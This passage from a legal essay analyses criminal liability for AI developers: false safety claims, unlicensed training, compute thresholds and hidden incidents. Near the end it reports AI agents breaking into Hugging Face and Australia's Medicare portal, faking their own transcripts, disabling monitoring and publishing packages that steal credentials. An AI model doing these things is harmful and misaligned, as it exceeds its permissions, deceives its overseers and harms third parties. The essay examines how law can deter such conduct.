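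| "Our assistant is safe." | It wrongly reveals a record about once in 100,000 questions. |
| "We are confident that no records will leak this year." | Corvane's experts put the chance of a leak at anything from 1 to 20 per cent. |
| "Our staff will review every suspicious request." | Corvane ends the reviews after six months to save money. |

Publishing the false result meets every test if whoever published it knew it was false. It puts patients' privacy at risk, cheats the hospitals, and would be wrong even if no statute prohibited it. It should be a crime, and usually is. Deciding who committed it is harder. Perhaps an engineer recorded the 12 successes, a manager left them out of a summary, and a press officer honestly repeated the summary. The manager is guilty if she meant to deceive the public, but the press officer is not guilty. If the number was lost because two teams used different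 spreadsheets, Corvane was careless but nobody lied, so a fraud conviction would misdescribe what happened.

The second statement is a half-truth, which American courts treat differently from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. A half-truth about a test can deceive people as much as a lie. Suppose a badly flawed assistant has a 1 in 5 chance of passing any given test. A company that runs five independent tests will get at least one pass about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and can then report the pass without saying anything false.

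Whether Corvane deserves punishment depends on why it left out the earlier results. Every summary leaves something out, and if Corvane repaired the assistant before the fifth test, the earlier results may no longer matter. If it changed nothing and hid four failures to win customers, it did the same wrong as in the first case and should be guilty of the same crime. A company that needs to keep some details secret can say so. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to describe the kind of material they removed and why.

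Saying "Our assistant is safe" should not be a crime on the facts in the table. A group of hospitals that asks the assistant a million questions a year would have about ten leaks. If clerks used to send 30 records a year to the wrong people, the assistant is an improvement, but a patient whose diagnosis leaked would be unlikely to call it safe. Until there is an agreed measure of safety, the statement is not clearly false, and an executive can sincerely believe it. The case changes if she has just told her board that the assistant is unsafe, because she is then lying about her own opinion. For ordinary vague assurances, a regulator could require companies to name the test they rely on when they call a product safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends much fuller safety records, modelled partly on aviation, because AI companies now reveal too little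 for outsiders to verify their claims. Such records would also help an honest executive prove what she knew.

A forecast is dishonest if the speaker claims more confidence than they have, not merely because it turns out to be wrong. If 20 companies each make a forecast with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be wrong (1 − 0.95^20). A law that punished failed forecasts would therefore often punish people for bad luck. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer.

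The facts in the table do not settle whether Corvane's forecast should be a crime, because they do not show which estimate its executive believed. If she found the 1 per cent estimate more convincing, she may have been honest, though she should have mentioned the disagreement. If she believed the 20 per cent estimate and still claimed to be confident, she deceived the hospitals. A prosecutor would need an email or a witness to show which she believed, and without such evidence the company should be acquitted.

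Corvane's promise to review suspicious requests was neither true nor false when Corvane made it, because it was about the future. But a person who makes a promise implies that she intends to keep it. If Corvane never planned to hire reviewers, it deceived the hospitals from the start. American courts have treated false promises of this kind as fraud since *Durland v. United States* (1896). Corvane stopped after six months, but that does not prove that it planned to, so a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a budget that never included the reviewers' pay.

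If Corvane meant the promise when it made it, whether it committed a crime should depend largely on whether it told the hospitals when it stopped the reviews. If it told them, it may still have breached its contract, and the hospitals can sue or leave. Making that a crime would mainly lead companies to promise less. But if Corvane stops the reviews and knowingly keeps the promise on its website, hospitals will reasonably think that the reviews continue. Corvane is then deceiving them about its current practice, and it should be guilty of a crime if it does so to keep their business. SB 53 makes such unannounced changes harder for large developers by requiring them to publish and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days.

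### Who is deceived, and who is hurt

In all five cases, the hospitals that read the statement would also suffer from a leak. By contrast, the hospital that the gang attacked may never have heard of Corvane or read anything it published. If Corvane had lied about the model's safety, it would have deceived customers and investors, but the hospital and its patients would have suffered the attack. An offence that required the person harmed to have relied on the lie would not cover this case.

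Investors' interests can conflict with those of the people in danger. Saniger's investors had reason to want the truth, because if the charges are right, they paid for technology that did not exist. But an investor in Corvane could profit from a lie that brought a dangerous model to market if she sold her shares before anyone found out. Fraud law protects investors' money and only incidentally protects the public. A ban on lying to regulators protects the public more directly, because regulators make decisions on behalf of people who will never read a safety report.

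A law against any false statement about AI safety, whoever hears it, would create free speech problems. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. No opinion had majority support, but most of the justices agreed that the law punished too much harmless lying. They also accepted that the state can punish fraud, perjury and lies to officials.

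Even countries with weaker protection for speech have good reasons to be cautious about prosecuting claims about safety. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and some of them work for companies that profit from optimism. If an employee writes an essay arguing that the danger is small, a jury should not have to decide whether she is right, even if most experts disagree with her. Holding an unpopular opinion is not fraud, but she could be guilty if she supported her argument with test results she had invented to win a contract.

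### Would companies say less?

The main practical objection to punishing misleading claims is that companies would stop talking about safety. SB 53 already gives a cautious lawyer some reason to recommend silence, because someone could challenge almost any public remark about catastrophic risk as misleading. The threat of prison would strengthen that reason.

If the threat of prosecution deters people from making statements about safety, the harm depends on which statements they stop making. Buyers would lose almost nothing if companies stopped calling their products "safe", but it would be a real loss if engineers stopped publishing detailed results because a lawyer might later find a mistake in them. An offence limited to material statements that the speaker knows to be false should discourage few honest engineers, since they can avoid it by reporting what they found and admitting what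 they do not know. Some may still worry, because an investigation is frightening and expensive even for people who did nothing wrong. The law can also require certain statements, as SB 53 does. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model, so it cannot lawfully protect itself by saying nothing.

The objection is strongest when a company admits something bad. A warning seldom makes anyone think a product is safer than it is, but it can be evidence that the company's earlier reassurances were false. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using these disclosures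 is legitimate, but it increases the risk that companies will hide their failures.

A legislature could reduce this danger by barring prosecutors from using a company's quick correction as proof that its original statement was a lie. American courts already apply a similar rule to accidents. If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because owners might otherwise avoid making repairs. The protection should apply only to companies that correct themselves before they learn of an investigation. Prosecutors should still be able to use the original test records, so that an executive who lied could be prosecuted even after issuing a correction.

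## Training a frontier model without a licence

Suppose Corvane's country now requires a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Corvane trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without applying for a licence. Its engineers run every test that the licensing agency would have asked for, keep the finished model on secure computers and find nothing alarming. They lie to nobody, and nothing bad happens. A false claim about safety would be wrong whatever the law said, but Corvane has only failed to get permission.

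A careless company might be just as lucky and would still be to blame. Corvane is a harder case because it was careful.

### How the verdict depends on the scheme

The strong form of the wrongfulness test requires conduct to be wrong independently of all law. Training a large model carefully was not wrong before the licence existed, so under this test it cannot be a crime. Dimock would look for a duty older than the licensing rule, and the best candidate is a duty not to be the only judge of whether one's own work endangers strangers. But Corvane could have met that duty by hiring an independent laboratory. The duty would therefore support convicting a developer who trained a model with no outside check, but not one who had such a check and lacked only the licence.

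On the moderate form, breaking a justified regulation can be wrong, so whether Corvane did wrong depends on the licensing scheme. Suppose the agency decides within 60 days, publishes its criteria and refuses only projects with inadequate safeguards. Developers then wait up to two months so that the public gets an outside check, and Corvane does wrong by avoiding that check. Now suppose the agency takes 14 months, favours companies with friends in government and spends most of its time on weather models. Developers have no duty to accept that, so convicting Corvane would fail the test, even though its conduct is the same in both cases.

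The weak form also allows an offence when the scheme would not work unless breaking it were a crime. Corvane would then be exploiting rivals who had waited because training without a licence was a crime, as in the knife case.

| Licensing scheme | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified, and effective with civil penalties | fails | passes | passes |
| Justified, but effective only if breaking it is a crime | fails | fails | passes |
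| Pointless or unfair | fails | fails | fails |

Even if Corvane does not escape liability altogether, on Lee's formula it answers only for its disobedience, because the training itself was careful. A court should be slower to dismiss its case under a de minimis rule than the bar owner's, because anyone could see that her greying customer was an adult. Developers' confidence in their own models is not good evidence that the models are safe, which is why an outside check is useful.

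### Plutonium, plague, surgery and driving

Criminal law already punishes competent people for doing things without permission, but the penalties vary enormously.

| Unlicensed activity | Fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing plutonium or running a reactor (United States) | Wilfulness | 10 years in prison |
| Possessing plague or anthrax bacteria without registration (United States) | Knowledge | 5 years in prison |
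| Practising medicine (New York) | None stated in the offence | 4 years in prison |
| Driving a car (Great Britain) | None | £1,000 fine |

The most obvious reason for the heavier penalties is danger. A flask of anthrax is dangerous whoever holds it, because an accident or a theft could kill many people. But the same 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that helps attackers or one that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training can be dangerous in itself, as when Alibaba's agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to the danger. A legislature that wants to copy the penalties for plutonium should have to show that a typical run above its threshold is dangerous enough to justify them.

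Britain does not generally forbid unregistered people to treat patients, and the main offence in its Medical Act is pretending to be registered. A patient who knows that a healer is not a doctor can consent to the risk. The people whom a frontier model endangers usually cannot, so the case for licensing developers is stronger than the case for licensing healers.

The driving test is a form of inspection. Police cannot watch every driver, so an examiner checks each one once, before they drive alone. A skilled driver who never took the test may endanger nobody, but other people cannot tell him apart from a bad one. The best explanation of what a careful Corvane did wrong is that it likewise left other people unable to tell it apart from a careless developer.

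An examiner can watch a learner drive before granting a licence, but an inspector can find out what a model is able to do only during training or afterwards. Before training starts, the inspector can check the company's security and its plans for monitoring the run. It may therefore make more sense to require notice before training, inspections during it and permission before release. A licence to train is easier to justify if a model could escape or be stolen before release, because permission to release it would then come too late.

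Training without a licence can also be unfair to companies that comply. If a rival waits 90 days for its licence and Corvane does not, Corvane gains a 90-day lead, worth about $1.2 billion for a model that brings in $5 billion a year. This is a good reason to take that money from Corvane, but a civil fine could do so without sending anybody to prison.

### Proposals from Congress and campaigners

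American state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that approach. Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed stricter controls, but several of these would not make unlicensed training a crime.

Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. Before deploying one, a developer would have had to test whether it made chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats easier to create. A new federal office could then have prohibited the deployment. The bill's only crime was knowingly deploying a model despite such a prohibition, punishable by up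 to ten years in prison. Other breaches carried civil fines of up to $1 million a day. Corvane's training run would not have been a crime, and neither would using the model inside the company, because "deploy" meant giving access to outsiders. The bill expired two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a stricter model bill in April 2024. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through it clause by clause. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model after the agency had rejected the application, or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, would have been a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. Corvane's offence would have been not applying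 for a permit at all, a misdemeanour with a sentence of six months to a year.

The draft had no sponsors in Congress when the Center released it, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a narrower version that centres on permits for deployment and exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

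Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) shows how far criminal penalties for AI work could reach, although it is not a licensing scheme and has not become law. The bill would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of AI technology to China. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties in export control law, which TechInformed (2025) gives as up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. TechInformed adds that the ban would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek's R1. A separate section would fine people who intentionally do AI research with Chinese universities or companies, but it sets no prison term. The bill's definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so a professor who built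 a flood-warning spreadsheet with colleagues in Shanghai could be fined $1 million, even if an inspection found her work harmless.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models, and certain decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Corvane's executive could face prison under such a law, because she knew that she had no licence.

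Draft treaties would go further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computation. A later draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under *Article IV* of this draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American bills' threshold, and would report any run above 10²² to an international agency before it began. The article does not make anything a crime, so each state would have to decide whether to enforce the ban with fines or prison. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the draft illustrative and says that its authors are not well versed in international law.

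| Proposal | Conduct | Fault | Maximum penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill of 2024 | Deploying a prohibited model | Knowledge | 10 years | Expired in January 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Training after a refusal | Knowledge | 25 years | No sponsors at its release |
| Hawley, 2025 | Trading AI technology with China | Wilfulness | 20 years | Not passed |
| Hawley, 2025 | AI research with Chinese institutions | Intention | $100 million fine | Not passed |
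| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Developing superintelligence, or advanced models without authorisation | Recklessness | 20 years | In committee in November 2026 |
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Left to each state | Left to each state | Not in force |

The Center's bill would be much more lenient toward a developer who never applies for a licence than toward one who applies and is refused. The Senate bill of 2024 had a similar gap. The office could prohibit a model only after a review, and a review could begin only after the developer gave notice. A company that released its model without giving notice would have risked a civil fine and a court order, but nobody at the company could have committed the bill's one crime.

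Mowshowitz dislikes the incentives in the Center's version, and he is right to, because the people with the most alarming plans would have the strongest reason not to apply for a licence. Suppose Corvane's executive thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agency would refuse her project. If she applies, she will probably have to abandon it or risk at least ten years in prison, whereas if she goes ahead without applying, she risks one year at most.

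The difference has some justification. A developer who goes ahead after a refusal knows that officials thought the project too dangerous, while one who never applied may not have realised that the law covered her. But a statute can distinguish these cases by what the developer knew. It could impose the same punishment on a developer who defied a refusal and one who avoided applying because she expected a refusal, and leave honest misunderstandings to civil penalties.

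### Models on the wrong side of the line

Legislators like computation thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and an inspector can check it later. But the number measures how much work went into a model, not what the model can do. Suppose Corvane has three projects:

| Model | Operations | Dangerous? | Needs a licence at 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
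| Hacking model | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| General model that can plan serious cyberattacks | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| The same general abilities, one year later | 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same general abilities, two years later | 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The protein model needs a licence and the hacking model does not, although the protein model used only about 20 per cent more computation. Raising the threshold to 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exempt both models, while lowering it to 0.8 × 10²⁶ would require licences for both.

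The last two rows assume that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. The computation needed to match the general model then falls below the threshold within a year, and any company with a sixth to a third of the original computation can copy its abilities without a licence. To keep up, the threshold would have to fall to between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, and by a total factor of 9 to 36 after two. The Senate bill of 2024 only required the government to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, so the threshold could have been badly out of date before Congress voted on a new one.

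A very low threshold lasts longer. If a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ operations, it would take between two and a half and four years to fall to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The treaty would let its technical staff change the limit. Barnett and Abeyta's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict dangerous AI research, which could slow the improvement in methods. But a low limit covers far more harmless work. The treaty would therefore allow exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Each exception requires somebody to decide which models are harmless, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking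 whether states are complying.

A developer can also evade a threshold by training a model up to 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, stopping, and calling the next stage a separate project. The law therefore has to count both stages together or limit each one. The draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a large model's answers to get similar abilities with much less computation.

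A threshold that catches too many systems is tolerable if crossing it only means filling in a form. Under the Center's 2024 bill, specialised systems such as weather forecasters could have used a "fast track" application of less than two pages. If crossing the threshold can mean prison, the statute also needs a fault requirement. Suppose an engineer plans a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but a hardware failure forces her to repeat 5 per cent of it and she ends at 1.008 × 10²⁶. She has broken the rule by accident and deserves at most a small fine. The offence should require that the defendant knew the run would cross the threshold, or saw that it had and carried on.

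### Making the result a crime

A ban on superintelligence targets the danger people fear, a machine that nobody can control, however much computation it took to train. It would not cover the protein model, and better training methods would not weaken the ban. But people also need to be able to find out before they act whether they would be committing a crime, which lawyers call fair notice. It lets people obey the law and stops prosecutors from deciding afterwards what the law meant.

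The Sanders and Casar bill shows how difficult this is, because its sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in Orlando Advocate, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". A model that equals human experts in law, mathematics, programming and translation, but cannot run a warehouse, might meet the first description but not the second. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some existing models already meet the first, so the choice of wording could determine whether today's leading companies would be committing a crime.

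Both descriptions also cover a system that could overthrow the government, but a developer can't realistically test for that ability by letting the system try. The sponsors say that their 20-year maximum resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. A developer also may not know what a model can do until after training it, whereas anyone who builds an atomic bomb knows what it is.

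Suppose an executive expects an ordinary improvement, but in the eighth week of training the model does far better than anyone predicted. She was not reckless when she began if she could not have known this would happen, but she may well become reckless if she sees the results and carries on. The case is harder if her two best experts disagreed beforehand, one putting the chance of such a result at 1 per cent and the other at 30. A jury could easily call her reckless just because the second expert turned out to be right.

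*Article I* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft treaty also prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Governments can argue over that phrase for months without anyone going to prison. But if it defined a crime, a researcher who published a faster training method would have to guess whether she was breaking the law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement turns the general ban into rules by starting with large training runs.

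A legislature could cite the danger of superintelligence to justify a licensing scheme, but define the crime as conduct a developer can recognise in advance. For example, an agency could notify a company in writing that its next model is likely to have a prohibited ability, and the company would commit the offence if it then trained the model. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to emergency orders. The company should be able to challenge the agency's finding before an independent judge.

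### Regulating the company instead of the model

A licence could also apply to the company. California's SB 53 already assigns duties in a similar way, since it defines "frontier developers" and "large developers" separately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The March 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators later replaced, defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million in computation and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train such models. It exempted universities when they were doing academic research.

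This kind of rule gives good notice, because a company knows what it has spent. If Corvane needed a licence to operate as a large developer, the licence would cover its hacking model, trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and everything else it trained. The rule would also remain effective for longer as training methods improve, because leading companies tend to spend what they save on more ambitious models.

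But a rule about companies would miss a new company that trains one dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's. It would also cover every harmless model Corvane makes. Such rules are therefore better for continuing duties, such as admitting inspectors, than for deciding which training runs are crimes. Knowingly avoiding registration could still be a crime, since it would hide all of a company's projects from inspectors.

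### The price of acting early

The best argument for a licence offence is that the state can act before a disaster. Prosecutors need only the computing log and proof that Corvane had no licence, and an agency can ask a court to stop the run in its first week. Early action matters because punishment cannot recover a model's weights once someone has stolen and copied them.

This ease of proof also leads to the main objection, which is that a court can convict Corvane without asking whether it was careful. The objection is much weaker if the only penalties are an order to stop and a fine that removes the advantage Corvane gained by training without a licence, since a careful developer could have avoided both by applying for one.

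A licence can also protect companies that are already large. Suppose that applying costs $10 million in audits, lawyers and lost time. That is 0.02 per cent of Corvane's annual revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a newcomer with $50 million. Romney's bill said that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but that statement would not reduce the cost of applying. Exempting small companies would help, but it would also leave their most dangerous models unlicensed.

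Officials' discretion over licences can do more damage than the cost of licensing. Under the Center's 2024 bill, officials would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation, which Mowshowitz worries could shut out newcomers or companies that had annoyed the government. The draft treaty gives its agency a related discretion over timing. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can go ahead if the agency does not answer within 30 days, but the agency may extend that period any number of times, subject to an appeal against excessive delay. A year of extensions would be harder on a newcomer than on an established company, which can sell its existing models while it waits.

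If an agency refuses a newcomer to protect its rivals, the refusal is not a justified regulation, and on the moderate form the newcomer may do no wrong by training its model anyway. Letting developers act on their own opinion of a refusal could still be dangerous, since most of them will think it was unfair. They should instead get a quick appeal to a judge who can overturn the decision. A court should be able to imprison only those who knowingly train a model after losing the appeal or letting the deadline pass, or who avoid applying because they expect a refusal. Corvane did neither, so its executive should keep her clean record, but the company should pay a fine of at least the $1.2 billion that its head start was worth.

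## Concealing dangerous capabilities and incidents

Before it releases a new model, Corvane wants to know whether the model would help amateurs attack hospitals. It asks ten volunteers with no hacking experience to break into a copy of a hospital's network with the model's help, and six succeed. Ten others try without the model, and none does. The executive in charge does not want outsiders to find out. Four different things she might do could all be called concealment:

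1. A regulator opens an inquiry, and she deletes the test records.
2. A statute requires developers to report such results, and she does not report them.
3. No statute requires a report, and she tells nobody.
4. She guesses beforehand what the test would show, and cancels it so as not to know.

Deleting the records is the easiest of these to punish. Under American federal law, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. Hiding an incident from investigators can also be a crime under existing law, so neither act needs a special law for AI. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was examining the company's security. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's head of security, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely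 stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him of obstruction and of concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation.

### When silence can be a crime

Silence is harder to punish, because criminal law generally punishes people for failing to act only if they had a legal duty to do so. In England and most American states, a stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond commits no crime, although a parent or a lifeguard would. Germany is stricter and can imprison people for up to a year for failing to help in an emergency. One reason for the narrower rule is that a duty to help everyone could take over a person's life, whereas a duty not to harm anyone is easy to meet. Another is that if 50 people on a beach do nothing, it is unclear which of them to charge.

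These reasons carry much less weight against someone who created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he knew about it he had to do what he reasonably could, such as calling the fire brigade.

If Corvane learns about the six break-ins a week after releasing the model, its position is much like Miller's. It has put hospitals in a danger they cannot see, and a warning would let them prepare. Corvane therefore has a moral duty to tell somebody who can act, whatever the statutes require. A reporting law only settles details such as whom to tell and how quickly. An offence of knowingly withholding such a warning passes even the strong form of the wrongfulness test.

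The duty is weaker while the model is still on Corvane's own computers, because Corvane can protect the hospitals by not releasing it, unless the model escapes or someone steals a copy. Outsiders cannot check how likely escape or theft is, so a legislature may have good reason to require a report at this stage too. But silence at this stage would be wrong mainly because the law required a report, so the offence would need the moderate form.

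Sometimes the developer did not create the danger. If Corvane's researchers notice that a freely published training method would give anyone's model the same ability, they are more like the stranger at the pond. They ought to tell the government, but a legislature that wanted to punish them for staying silent would have to defend a general duty to rescue.

### Airbags, dehumidifiers and the 737 MAX

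American carmakers must tell the federal safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Since 2000, people who deceive the regulator about a defect have faced up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly lied or concealed information, that they specifically intended to mislead the regulator, and that the defect has killed or seriously injured someone. People who did not know that their violation would lead to an accident that killed or seriously injured someone avoid punishment if they correct the violation within a reasonable time.

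Some staff at General Motors knew by about spring 2012 that a faulty ignition switch could stop a car's airbags from inflating, but the company did not tell the regulator until February 2014. More than 100 people died in crashes linked to the switch. Prosecutors charged no employees, but in 2015 they charged GM under general laws against fraud and concealment. The company admitted the facts and paid $900 million, and a court later dismissed the charges at the prosecutors' request.

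Consumer product law applies more directly to companies that stay silent about a danger. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product could be seriously hazardous, though it may first take a short time to investigate. Companies that report late can face civil penalties, and people who knowingly and wilfully fail to report can go to prison for up to five years. Simon Chu and Charley Loh ran companies that sold dehumidifiers in the United States. They learned in 2012 that the machines were catching fire, but kept selling them for months without telling the commission. In 2023 a jury acquitted them of wire fraud but convicted them of failing to report, and a judge later sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

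The Boeing case concerned information withheld before any accident. In 2016, a Boeing technical pilot learned that flight-control software on the 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down in more situations than the company had told the regulator. According to prosecutors, he and a colleague kept this from the officials who decided what training pilots needed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed in 2021 to postpone the case in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2022.

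In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then agreed to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that he did not believe the dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the power to refuse it.

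Nobody at GM or Boeing went to prison, so the burden fell mostly on shareholders. The dehumidifier case is a better model for AI. Under the law in that case, companies must report many kinds of danger, but only people who know about the danger and wilfully fail to report it commit a crime, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone lied. The vehicle law requires a death or serious injury, which suits AI less well because an executive who hides a danger is just as much to blame if nobody has exploited it yet.

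An AI model that can break into a hospital's computers may be working just as its engineers intended, so it is not plainly defective, as a dehumidifier that catches fire is. Legislatures therefore have to specify what developers must report, and the first AI laws do this badly.

### What AI laws require developers to report

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that California allows much more time for reporting than New York does. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's reports will go to the Department of Financial Services.

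| Law | What must be reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

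*California SB 53* (2025) gives a developer only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

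In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition, which New York and Illinois share. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test's design favoured a duty to report, because OpenAI meant it to measure hacking skills, not to bring out an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increased risk of catastrophe, because the attack did limited financial damage and came nowhere near killing 50 people. In August, a California emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

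Later evidence makes deception easier to show. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, some of the agents had faked their own transcripts. But LawAI adds that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it was not, SB 53 did not require a report about it.

The European definition has other gaps. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. The Act also may not apply to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI told the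 AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

A company should not be convicted of failing to report an incident if specialists who read the statute carefully doubt that it required a report. A legislature that wants to make silence a crime must first define the duty to report more clearly. LawAI would require developers to report events they can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is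 getting even stronger* (2026) also include wider incident reporting.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government website, it broke into another, a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath, largely from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of earlier runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office first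 heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why they had not contacted ministers, he said they had thought of the breach as a technical matter.

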